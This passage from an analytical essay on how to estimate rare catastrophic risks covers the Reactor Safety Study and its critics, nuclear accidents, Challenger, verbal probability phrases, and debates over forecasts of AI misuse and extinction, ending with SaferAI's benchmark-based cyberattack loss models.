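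The Union of Concerned Scientists attacked both the study and the way officials used it. The Harvard Crimson's *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC* (1974) reports its complaint that, whenever officials summarised the draft for the public, the "restrictions, limitations and uncertainties have all dwindled and vanished." The group still needed an estimate of its own, and it published one in 1977. *Cambridge-Based Scientists Predict Nuclear Related Deaths* (Brown, 1977) gives its forecast of more than 14,000 deaths from reactor accidents by 2000 if the country built a large nuclear programme of up to 1,000 plants. A consultant to the NRC replied that Rasmussen's study would, if anything, overstate the results of an accident. The country built only about a tenth as many reactors, so the forecast never had a proper test.

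The most careful review came from a committee led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The NRC set it up in 1977, after Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study's summary gave a misleading impression of certainty, and appointed both critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the event-tree and fault-tree method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, but they thought much less of how the study team had carried it out.

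Their worst example concerns control rods, which shut a reactor down when they slide into the core. The team needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. It began with two extreme models. If rods fail independently, at 1 in 10,000 each, all three fail one time in a trillion. If one failure in every hundred takes the other rods with it, all three fail one time in a million. The team then took the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product:

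√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion

An ordinary average of the same two numbers is about one in 2 million, 500 times higher, and nothing about control rods favours either kind of average. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this choice "boggles the mind".

The NRC's staff later estimated the chance of shutdown failure from an actual case, in which a test had found the shutdown system of a US-designed reactor in Germany out of order. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault would last two weeks on average, so the chance of finding the system broken when it was needed was about 6 in 100,000, four or five times the study's estimate. The study's indefensible step had not made its answer for the whole system wildly wrong in this instance, but nobody could have known that from the calculation.

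The committee could not tell whether the overall probability of a core melt was too high or too low, because it had no way to weigh the study's errors against each other. Some errors pushed the estimate up. The team had often used the pessimistic assumptions that regulators prefer, and it gave no credit for operators improvising, as they did at Browns Ferry. Other errors pushed it down, such as the weak treatment of common causes and the dismissal of fires and earthquakes. The committee was certain only that the error bounds were "greatly understated", and it declined to say what they should have been. In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought that Rasmussen agreed. In the terms used earlier, the committee found that the study was falsely precise but did not judge whether it was accurate.

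Where data were too thin, the review group advised engineers to give bounds instead of a single figure and to use the trees to show how an accident could unfold. It didn't conclude that they should stop calculating. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, went further and doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show, with high confidence, that the risk was far below the limit set by experience.

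### What the regulator withdrew

The NRC's staff disagreed about what the committee had told them. At a meeting in December 1978 (transcript in NRC 1978), one commissioner said he had understood Lewis to mean that the uncertainties were too large for the numbers to be usable "either absolutely or relatively". A staff member replied that this was in dispute, and that some colleagues seemed to have read their own opinions into the report. The written report is more favorable to relative estimates, listing information about the relative probabilities of different accidents among the study's main successes.

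In 1975 the commission called the study "soundly based and impressive". In a policy statement of 18 January 1979, it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary" and said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable. Stephen Lewis, one of the commission's lawyers, sent the statement to the parties in a licensing case (Lewis 1979).

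The statement withdrew less than the newspapers suggested. The *New York Times* headline was "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study", but the commission told its staff to keep using parts of the study where the data were adequate, and it supported wider use of PRA. A staff survey had found only three uses of the study that needed another look, including a report on failed shutdowns that used the core-melt figure as a benchmark for a safety target. However, the survey's covering memo expressed concern that the numbers might have improperly reassured people about particular safety problems, an influence that a document search would easily miss.

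### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks after the statement, on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the secondary cooling system at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. The backup pumps did not deliver water either, which Bartel attributes to an unauthorised maintenance procedure. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should, but then it stuck open while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Coolant escaped for hours. The operators misread the situation and shut down pumps that the core needed, and part of the core melted. Very little radiation reached the public.

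The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was a small loss of coolant made worse by human error. Before Rasmussen's study, engineers had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. His team found that small leaks, human error and transients (disturbances that force a reactor to shut down) contributed more to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding.

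The team had not predicted the accident at Three Mile Island. Its analysis of the Surry plant included no sequence in which a misleading instrument leads operators to switch off pumps they need, and Three Mile Island's reactor came from a different manufacturer. The accident supports the study's ranking of dangers and its claim that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant. It counts somewhat against the study's estimate of how often core melts occur. If American plants had logged about 500 reactor-years by then, a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years gave only a 2.5% chance of one so soon.

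Official inquiries into the accident called for more risk assessment. According to Wellock's short history on the NRC's website, *The Reactor Safety Study: The Birth, Death and Rebirth of PRA*, the method had been out of favor for two months. The NRC paid for research on human error, fires and earthquakes, the subjects that reviewers had found weakest. In 1990 it published *Severe Accident Risks*, known as NUREG-1150, as a successor to Rasmussen's study. The new study covered five plants and drew on fifteen more years of data. According to Bartel, its results were similar to the original's but showed the plants to be safer. The NRC had conceded in 1979 that the review of the first study was inadequate, and this time it appointed a committee of American and foreign experts to review the work.

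The NRC came to call its approach "risk-informed" regulation. In a 1995 policy statement, it sought more use of PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as methods and data allowed, but as a complement to the older rules. Those rules require several independent layers of protection whatever the calculated probability. A 1998 guide explained how a plant's owner could use PRA to support a change to its licence terms. The main question there is how much the change would add to the risk, and many errors in the estimate of total risk cancel out of that difference, much as they do in Righetti's ratio.

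### Prediction and record

The strongest defence of the original number came from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the US electricity industry. EPRI commissioned a report that compared its own reviews of the study with the Lewis committee's. The report concluded that the study's mean was most likely too pessimistic by a factor of 12, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than 4. EPRI had a clear interest in defending the study, but the report also found the study's error bars too small by a factor of 13, and so agreed with Lewis and colleagues on the question they thought most important.

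A follow-up article, *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981), conceded less, arguing that the error bounds were not necessarily "greatly" understated and that the median could not be too low by more than a factor of 4. It tested the prediction against three records: US commercial reactors, light-water reactors (the ordinary water-cooled type) worldwide, and the worldwide record with the US Navy's reactors added. The choice of record matters because the navy's reactors add many years of operation without a meltdown. Lewis and colleagues had counted some 2,000 such years and called their relevance "questionable".

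The record is much longer now. The table uses rounded totals up to March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami led to core melts in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The last column gives the chance of seeing at least that many events if the true rate were one in 20,000 and the events were independent.

| Reactors and events | Reactor-years | Core melts | Observed rate | Chance if 1 in 20,000 is right |
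|---|---|---|---|---|
| US commercial reactors | 3,600 | 1 | 1 in 3,600 | 16% |
| Light-water reactors worldwide, counting accidents | 11,000 | 2 | 1 in 5,500 | 11% |
| Light-water reactors worldwide, counting reactors | 11,000 | 4 | 1 in 2,750 | 0.2% |
| All power reactors, counting accidents | 14,500 | 3 | 1 in 4,800 | 4% |
| All power reactors, counting reactors | 14,500 | 5 | 1 in 2,900 | 0.1% |

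Every row gives a rate four to seven times higher than the prediction, around or just beyond the top of the study's stated range. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because one event in 3,600 reactor-years gives only a very rough estimate of a rate, and the very low percentages are calculated as if the three Fukushima reactors failed independently, when one tsunami disabled them all. EPRI's correction fits the record worse than the original prediction does. Dividing one in 20,000 by twelve gives one in 240,000, and at that rate the chance of even a single core melt in the whole US record would be about 1 in 70.

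Each accident's inclusion in the table can be challenged. The fourth and fifth rows include Chernobyl, whose Soviet design was unlike any that Rasmussen's team examined. Someone who counts Chernobyl might also count older experimental reactors in which some fuel melted, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966. At Three Mile Island the molten fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel, but the study normally used "core melt" to mean fuel that melts through the concrete floor, and by that definition the American count is zero.

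Whether to count Fukushima against the study is the hardest question. Its reactors belonged to the same General Electric family as Peach Bottom, so the design gives little reason to exclude them. But a tsunami caused the accident, and Rasmussen's team had modelled failures that begin inside the plant and had set earthquakes aside as unimportant. A defender can fairly say that the calculation never covered such an event. However, the executive summary said that the team had analysed earthquakes and floods too, and that it was unlikely to have overlooked anything that would significantly change the overall risk. Leaving Fukushima out is therefore defensible when judging the calculation, but not when judging what officials claimed for it.

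### The number and the structure

The central figure was probably too low by a factor of less than ten, which is respectable for an accident that had never happened at such a plant. The headline figure misled people mainly because officials gave it too narrow a range and compared it with well-measured risks, counting only early deaths. They also presented the total for the accidents the team had modelled as though it covered every possible accident (the next section discusses incomplete models in general).

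The structure underlying the Reactor Safety Study's numbers proved more useful than the numbers themselves. It identified the loss of all electrical power at a plant as an important danger, although the NRC didn't issue a rule about it until 1988. Loss of power also destroyed the reactors at Fukushima after the tsunami knocked out the emergency supply. The structure still had gaps, since a ranking leaves out any fire or earthquake that nobody listed.

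The clearest success concerned two valves at the Surry plant that separated the reactor's high-pressure water from a low-pressure emergency cooling system. If both failed, the pressure could burst that system's pipes, and the plant would lose its coolant and the equipment meant to replace it at the same time. Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt by this route at 4 in a million a year. The regulatory staff objected that the team had no data on such valves failing open and had instead used the rate at which they leak, which might be ten or a hundred times higher. The number stayed in dispute, but by 1978 the weakness had been dealt with at the reactors that had it.

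## The case that numbers for rare and novel events mislead

Some safety scientists think the 1975 reactor study's faults came from its method, and that any estimate of a rare event made the same way will share them. Their most basic complaint is that a model can include only the routes to disaster that somebody thought of.

### Routes that nobody listed

In March 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected their test, Castle Bravo, to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, an ingredient that supplied most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the test as an example of experts in a hard science getting a model wrong when they knew the stakes. Wider ranges for the quantities in the model would have helped little,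 because the model didn't include the lithium-7 reaction.

*Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013), a study of how nuclear risk assessment kept its credibility after the 2011 meltdowns, argues that an estimate can be wrong by orders of magnitude when an accident happens for reasons nobody anticipated. Engineers often defend their estimates by pointing to generous error margins, but Downer replies that such margins assume the calculation is roughly right. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that very complex systems have billions of possible accidents, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. If a plant had a billion independent ways to fail, too many for any analyst to list, and each had a yearly chance of one in a billion, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 63%.

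Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, catalogued flaws in quantitative risk assessments of engineered systems, using the research literature, published peer reviews and their own experience as reviewers. The flaws include leaving out natural disasters, software, human error or organisational failure, and studying normal running but overlooking start-up and maintenance. They grade an assessment by its worst flaws. At the lowest level, a reader can't reconstruct what the analysts did. At the next, "the noise is greater than the signal" because the flaws create more uncertainty than the analysts set out to measure.

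Righetti's bioterrorism model would get a poor grade. It uses different values for the same input in different places, which is a level-two flaw. Its estimate of the chance that a release causes an epidemic relies on private conversations, and an unavailable source is a level-one flaw. He could fix the inconsistent values in an afternoon, but publishing the conversations might help an attacker. Any public model of a dangerous misuse will probably have the same problem.

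Rae and colleagues think many of the same flaws apply to qualitative assessments, and are probably as common there, so they don't conclude that analysts should switch from numbers to words. A story is incomplete too, because it follows only one route. With a written model, a critic can at least see which routes are included and add another.

I think that is a good answer to anyone who would replace the numbers with stories, but people easily mistake a percentage for the total risk, and nobody makes that mistake with a single story. Adding a forgotten route can only raise the total, while adding a forgotten defence lowers it, so it is often unclear whether the estimate is too high or too low.

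In 2004 George Apostolakis, an advocate of quantitative risk assessment, answered critics with a more modest defence of the practice. He did not defend total risk figures, but argued that quantifying helps people rank scenarios, combine knowledge from different disciplines and see where they need more research. Rae and colleagues find this plausible but untested, since nobody has run controlled comparisons with cheaper methods. They reject outright the claim that total risk figures are accurate enough to base decisions on.

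### Steps that succeed together

Suppose an attack needs five steps, each with a 10% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds one time in 100,000. Now suppose there is a 1% chance of some condition that makes all five succeed, such as an unusually gifted attacker or an AI system that is good at every stage. The chance of success is then about 1 in 100, a thousand times higher.

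The error is hard to notice because all five estimates can be correct. In the table, each step considered alone still has a 10% chance, which already includes the 1% condition.

| Step | Chance considered alone | Chance once the earlier steps have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 10% | 59% |
| 4 | 10% | 94% |
| 5 | 10% | 99% |

The middle column multiplies to 1 in 100,000, and the right-hand column to 1 in 100. The right-hand figures rise because each success is evidence that the attacker is one of the few for whom everything works.

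*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, cites the forecaster Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies out to 1.6%. But a candidate who survives the early stages is more likely to survive the later ones. Silver later acknowledged that the estimate was far too low.

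Defenders reply that analysts know about shared causes and can model them. Rasmussen's team did so for the feedwater valves, and Righetti for practical success. The solution is to estimate the right-hand column of the table. titotal doesn't advise against dividing problems into stages, because plans with many hard stages do fail more often. Someone who ignored the stages would have overrated earlier outsiders, such as Herman Cain.

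The reply is correct but hard to put into practice. An expert who would give step four a 10% chance on its own has to raise that to 94% on learning that the first three steps succeeded, and I doubt that many would go that far. The answer also depends almost entirely on one number, the chance of the shared condition. If that were 0.1% instead of 1%, the attack would succeed about one time in 1,000, and careful estimates of the five separate steps would hardly change the result. For AI misuse, this suggests spending less effort on the individual steps and more on whether one system could help with all of them.

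Some shared causes of failure arise only after an accident starts. Fukushima had six reactors on one site, and Downer describes how fallout from the first explosion made the area around the neighbouring reactors too radioactive for workers to bring them under control. An analyst who assessed each reactor separately would have missed this risk.

### When the argument itself is wrong

A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion is giving the probability *if its argument is sound*. Ord and colleagues point out that this is a different quantity from the probability of the catastrophe. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

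P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. Suppose the argument looks solid, so that the chance of a serious flaw is only one in a thousand. Suppose also that the catastrophe is unlikely even if there is a flaw, again at one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁶

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. About a thousandth of it comes from the report's calculation, and the rest comes from the possibility that the calculation is wrong.

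One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that a risk calculation is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

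One of their examples is a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State. Some people feared that it might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. A safety analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion for each year of operation, but its argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

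The argument was flawed because it treated the survival of the Earth and Moon under natural bombardment as evidence of safety, when people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. The collider had run for five years before anyone corrected this. The corrected upper bound on the risk was below one in a trillion a year, so the flaw had not hidden any danger, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

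The main test case for Ord and colleagues is the larger collider at CERN. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists who assessed the collider's safety spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. A figure that small describes the argument and gives almost no information about the actual risk. The published assessment took a better approach, giving no probability and setting out three arguments, each of which applies if the one before it fails. The first is that established theory predicts that any tiny black holes would evaporate. The second concerns their electric charge. The third is that dense old stars have survived ages of bombardment by cosmic rays. Ord and colleagues recommend this approach because independent arguments are unlikely to all be wrong.

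Doubt about a tiny probability nearly always raises it, because there is very little room below one in a billion. The objection that an error could just as easily mean the risk is lower than reported holds only for ordinary probabilities. Another objection is that the formula applies to *Probing the Improbable* too. *Probing the Improbable* accepts this, and shows that even someone who gives its argument only a 10% chance of being right should raise the one in a billion to about one in ten million.

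A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows what to put for P(X|not A), and people tend to choose too high a figure. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes being asked how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to erupt in the next fifty years. Wanting to be humble, he says 5%. Geologists' figures imply about 1 in 14,000, so his estimate is about 700 times too high.

The table illustrates how much this could matter for AI misuse by applying the formula to Righetti's baseline of 0.15% a year, with invented values for the chance and effect of a flaw.

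| Estimate if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Chance of the harm if it is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 0.15% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.15% |
| 0.15% | 1 in 5 | 1% | 0.32% |
| 0.15% | 1 in 5 | 0.01% | 0.12% |

In these examples, even a one in five chance of a serious flaw changes the baseline by at most about a factor of two, which is well inside Righetti's own range. The argument weakens reassuring estimates much more. If an AI developer calculated that its safeguards had reduced the chance of a catastrophe to one in a hundred million, outsiders would mainly want to know how likely the calculation was to be wrong.

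### Organisations and the numbers they need

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew, and reported their answers in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report. Working engineers said roughly 1 in 100, and managers said 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could expect to lose one shuttle in 300 years of daily launches.

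Earlier rocket flights provided a check on this. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might achieve slightly better than 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

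The managers also treated warnings as reassurance. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case through a third of the seal's radius. Officials said this left "a safety factor of three". But the seals were never meant to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign of something nobody understood. Feynman compared this reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. He suggested that managers either wanted to protect their funding by assuring the government of success, or sincerely believed their number because they hardly talked to their engineers.

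Rae and colleagues tell reviewers to watch for results that look contrived, such as a risk that exactly meets an external target. A reviewer might question Righetti's estimate of the additional harm, which falls right at OpenAI's threshold. The match may be a coincidence, and he also published his reviewers' lower figures. AI developers benefit from low estimates, and groups that campaign about AI risk may get more attention from high ones, so pressure could come from either side. Ord and colleagues expect both advocates and protesters to build models that give them the answer they want.

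But the *Challenger* case is also an argument for writing numbers down. In one document, NASA had contrasted "numerical probability usage" with "engineering judgment" and preferred judgement for crewed flights. Both groups could have agreed that the shuttle was "safe enough". Asking each for a probability revealed that their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. The engineers' estimate was much closer to the actual record of two shuttles lost in 135 flights over the whole programme.

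*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to treat warnings of disaster, uses *Challenger* to defend rough probabilities for AI. It argues that the engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that people have to work with contested expert estimates whenever "doing nothing" is just one of the options. The conclusion seems right, but the comparison makes AI forecasts look better grounded than they are. The engineers had a record of 2,900 rocket flights, and nobody has one like it for engineered epidemics, so a similar gap between two groups of AI experts could last for decades.

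A failed prediction doesn't always settle the matter anyway. Downer examined what officials, journalists and industry bodies wrote after Fukushima and found that they protected the credibility of risk assessment in four ways:

| Defence | What people argued after Fukushima | Downer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The assessment didn't fail | The tsunami was larger than the plant's designers had to allow for | Choosing what to allow for is part of the assessment |
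| The failure isn't relevant elsewhere | The reactors were old, and Japanese regulation was unusually weak | American engineers designed the reactors, and US regulators had repeatedly approved the same type |
| People broke the rules | The operator had hidden safety problems | People always break some rules, so an assessment has to include that |
| Experts have fixed the problem | Regulators have reviewed their assumptions about flooding | A better assessment may still contain other errors |

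He accepts that each defence is sometimes correct. Scientists don't abandon a theory at the first awkward result, and if your kitchen thermometer reads 98 degrees in boiling water, it is reasonable to suspect the thermometer. But he objects that nuclear experts have used such arguments after every major accident, so no accident ever counts against the method.

He also thinks the low numbers made the disaster worse. Before 2011, a widely cited estimate was one severe accident per reactor every 100,000 years, and authorities that believed such figures saw little reason to prepare. When the power failed at Fukushima, workers borrowed torches from nearby houses to read the gauges. Their radiation meters couldn't display the levels a serious accident would produce.

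Forecasters could make the same excuses after an AI-assisted attack. Someone who had estimated the risk at 0.15% a year could say that rare events happen, that the attacker belonged to a group outside the model, or that a company had ignored its own safeguards. Someone who had predicted an attack could explain away a decade without one just as easily. Forecasters can best guard against this by saying in advance what would change their minds. A bare probability for a rare event doesn't do that, but a model with separate inputs can, because evidence about some of the inputs will arrive much sooner than an epidemic would.

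### Whether governments may act on such numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a number without a sound basis doesn't provide one. They direct this criticism at governments, and don't object in principle to giving one-off events a probability or to academics who make forecasts about AI. Their topic is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

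Narayanan and Kapoor consider three possible foundations for estimating the probability of extinction by AI. An insurer estimates your chance of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a giant asteroid impact that nobody has seen, because they can work out from physics and thousands of small impacts how frequency falls with size, but no such theory covers AI and the institutions that govern it. The third foundation is a forecaster's judgement, which might deserve trust if the forecaster had a good record. But a record on elections is weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, and they calculate that it could take about a hundred million scored forecasts to expose a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1%.

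Critics of these estimates also point to how much the judgements vary. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said almost zero. Participants argued for months, with rewards for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

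The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. titotal describes surveys in which the institute asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. When it asked for a percentage, the median answer was 2%. When it gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked people to complete "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million. At least one of those answers is wrong by a factor of several hundred.

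Narayanan and Kapoor worry about how such estimates will be used, because even a 1% chance of billions of deaths could seem to justify stopping AI development. *The nontrivial probability gambit*, a Reflective Altruism blog post, criticises a similar move, in which people assign a modest-sounding 1% to an implausible claim and then argue from the size of the stakes. On this view, putting the probability at 1% instead of one in a million is a strong claim that needs strong evidence.

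The missing reference class is a smaller problem for misuse, because criminals already attack computer networks and terrorists already kill people. titotal discusses a database of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks in which the number of deaths follows a regular curve. Extending the curve to human extinction gives a probability of 3 in a billion over fifty years. He advises readers not to take this figure seriously, because it extrapolates across seven orders of magnitude from data that cover three. An epidemic with 10,000 deaths lies only about one order of magnitude beyond the data, but most of those attackers used weapons that don't spread from person to person, so the curve may be a poor guide to deaths from a virus.

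Researchers can test whether AI helps novices in a laboratory, and epidemiologists understand how diseases spread, but no experiment can measure how many people would try to start an epidemic. Forecasters' records on very rare events are also as hard to check here as in any other field.

The argument about justification also applies to AI misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor give restrictions on openly released AI models as an example of a burdensome policy, and misuse is one of the main reasons people propose such restrictions. A government that banned open models because of an estimated risk of, say, 1% a year would have to explain to the people who lost out why 1% was a better estimate than 0.1%. For less burdensome measures, such as screening orders for dangerous DNA, a much rougher estimate would be enough.

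Soon after the essay appeared, Hickman (2024) replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She discloses at the start that she works for Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Her main example is a question that Metaculus opened in December 2021 on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Within days the forecasters put the chance at 34%. By late January it was 45%, and on 11 February it jumped to 70%, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. She argues that news readers had no obvious way to combine the conflicting articles, but they could follow a single forecast as it changed.

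This shows that forecasters can be useful on an event with no close precedent. It doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about extinction, because they accept that forecasting works in geopolitics, where wars are common enough to learn from and most questions resolve within a few years. Hickman's partial answer is to put less trust in the long-run forecasts of people who keep being wrong about the pace of AI progress. That is a reasonable test of how well people understand the technology, but a weaker test of whether they understand terrorists.

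Hickman's stronger point is that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. They also recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates", and she asks which range. They do explain why they treat the two sides differently: those who want to restrict other people's freedom have to prove their case, and those who don't may stay uncertain. But a government that leaves a dangerous model unrestricted also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and it owes them a justification too.

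## The case that explicit numbers show where people disagree

Hickman asked about the size of the risk because she wanted Narayanan and Kapoor to say what they believed precisely enough for someone to argue with it. The answer didn't have to be accurate. Numbers can serve this purpose even if the model behind them leaves out some routes or the dependence between steps. Much of the evidence that numbers help in this way comes from people who used only words and didn't notice that they disagreed.

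### Agreement in words only

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies concluded in a joint estimate that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the planner, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

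In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent reports putting the same question to his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, the CIA panel that had agreed on the wording. Their answers ranged from odds of 20-80 to odds of 80-20. They had thought they agreed, so the phrase had misled its writers as well as its readers. The estimate was the 29th in its series, and Kent wondered how many of the others rested on the same kind of apparent agreement.

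Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to assign numerical odds to phrases about likelihood. They started with eleven phrases but cut them to five because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. The five ranged from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6) to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5). Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", resisted. One accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision", much the same complaint critics now make about AI risk estimates.

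Kent also wanted analysts to write only "possible" for events that nobody could put odds on. Someone could accept his whole argument and still count an epidemic started by a lone attacker among those events.

Some phrases are less ambiguous than "serious possibility". In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reports a survey that found general agreement about "probable" but much disagreement about other terms. A fixed list of definitions might therefore seem to be enough, and the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, has one. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" a probability below 10%.

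Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested how readers interpret the panel's probability phrases. They gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the panel's report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the writers intended, and the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the sentences, while a second could click to see the panel's definitions of the phrases. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each phrase, either the panel's own or a narrower one within it.

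| Phrase | Panel's meaning | Median reading without numbers in the text | Median reading with numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Individual answers varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the volunteers read "very likely" as below 70%. Definitions helped little when readers had to look them up. About half the volunteers gave a range for "very unlikely" that was entirely above 10%, whether or not they had access to the table. Putting numbers in the text helped more, but 41% of best estimates still fell outside the panel's range, down from 53%.

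The experiment probably exaggerates the problem at the low end. Budescu and colleagues rewrote some sentences to get enough with negative phrases. One of these said it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent, and some volunteers may have lost track of the negatives. But a later survey of 10,000 people in 24 countries found the same general result. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% interpreted the phrases as the panel intended, and 40% did so when they also saw numbers.

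Verbal scales have another weakness that matters more for unprecedented harms. The panel's lowest phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, which includes both Righetti's baseline of 0.15% a year and a risk of one in a billion. Two experts could therefore both use the phrase correctly and still disagree by a factor of more than a million. The verbal risk ratings that AI companies publish could hide similar disagreements.

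### Nine models of cyberattack

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI applied this argument to AI misuse. In the paper that sets out its method, Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction of a "significant" rise in harm is hard to disprove. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damages and yearly losses stay the same, that counts against the model, and researchers know to review its inputs. Publishing the inputs also lets each expert identify the input they dispute.

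The companion study applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They range from amateurs who alter a company's invoices to the best-resourced state hackers stealing missile designs. In between come data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks. Each model estimates the expected loss in dollars:

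expected loss a year = attackers × attempts per attacker a year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network, gaining administrator privileges and moving to other machines. Murray and colleagues took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics.

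To connect these factors to AI, the researchers used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of security puzzles, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to estimate what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could reliably solve everything up to a given task but nothing harder. The answers form a table that anyone can use to convert a new system's test results into an estimated loss.

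The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine worked on only one of the models, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. It had ten factors, each paired with five benchmark tasks, so each expert had to give 50 estimates in each of the method's two rounds, with a discussion led by superforecasters in between. (Whether discussion brings estimates closer together is a separate question from whether it shows where they differ.)

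The estimates for the other eight models came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's language model, which the researchers prompted to play five different security experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. Claude also produced estimates for the ransomware model, so the researchers could compare them with those of the nine people.

### Where the experts differed

The nine experts disagreed far more about quantities (attackers, attempts and damage) than about how likely each step was to succeed. Their estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the imagined AI system became more capable. This is partly arithmetic, since a step that already succeeds half the time can at most double its success rate, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But the factors are multiplied together, so a tenfold disagreement about the number of attackers changes the estimated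 loss tenfold.

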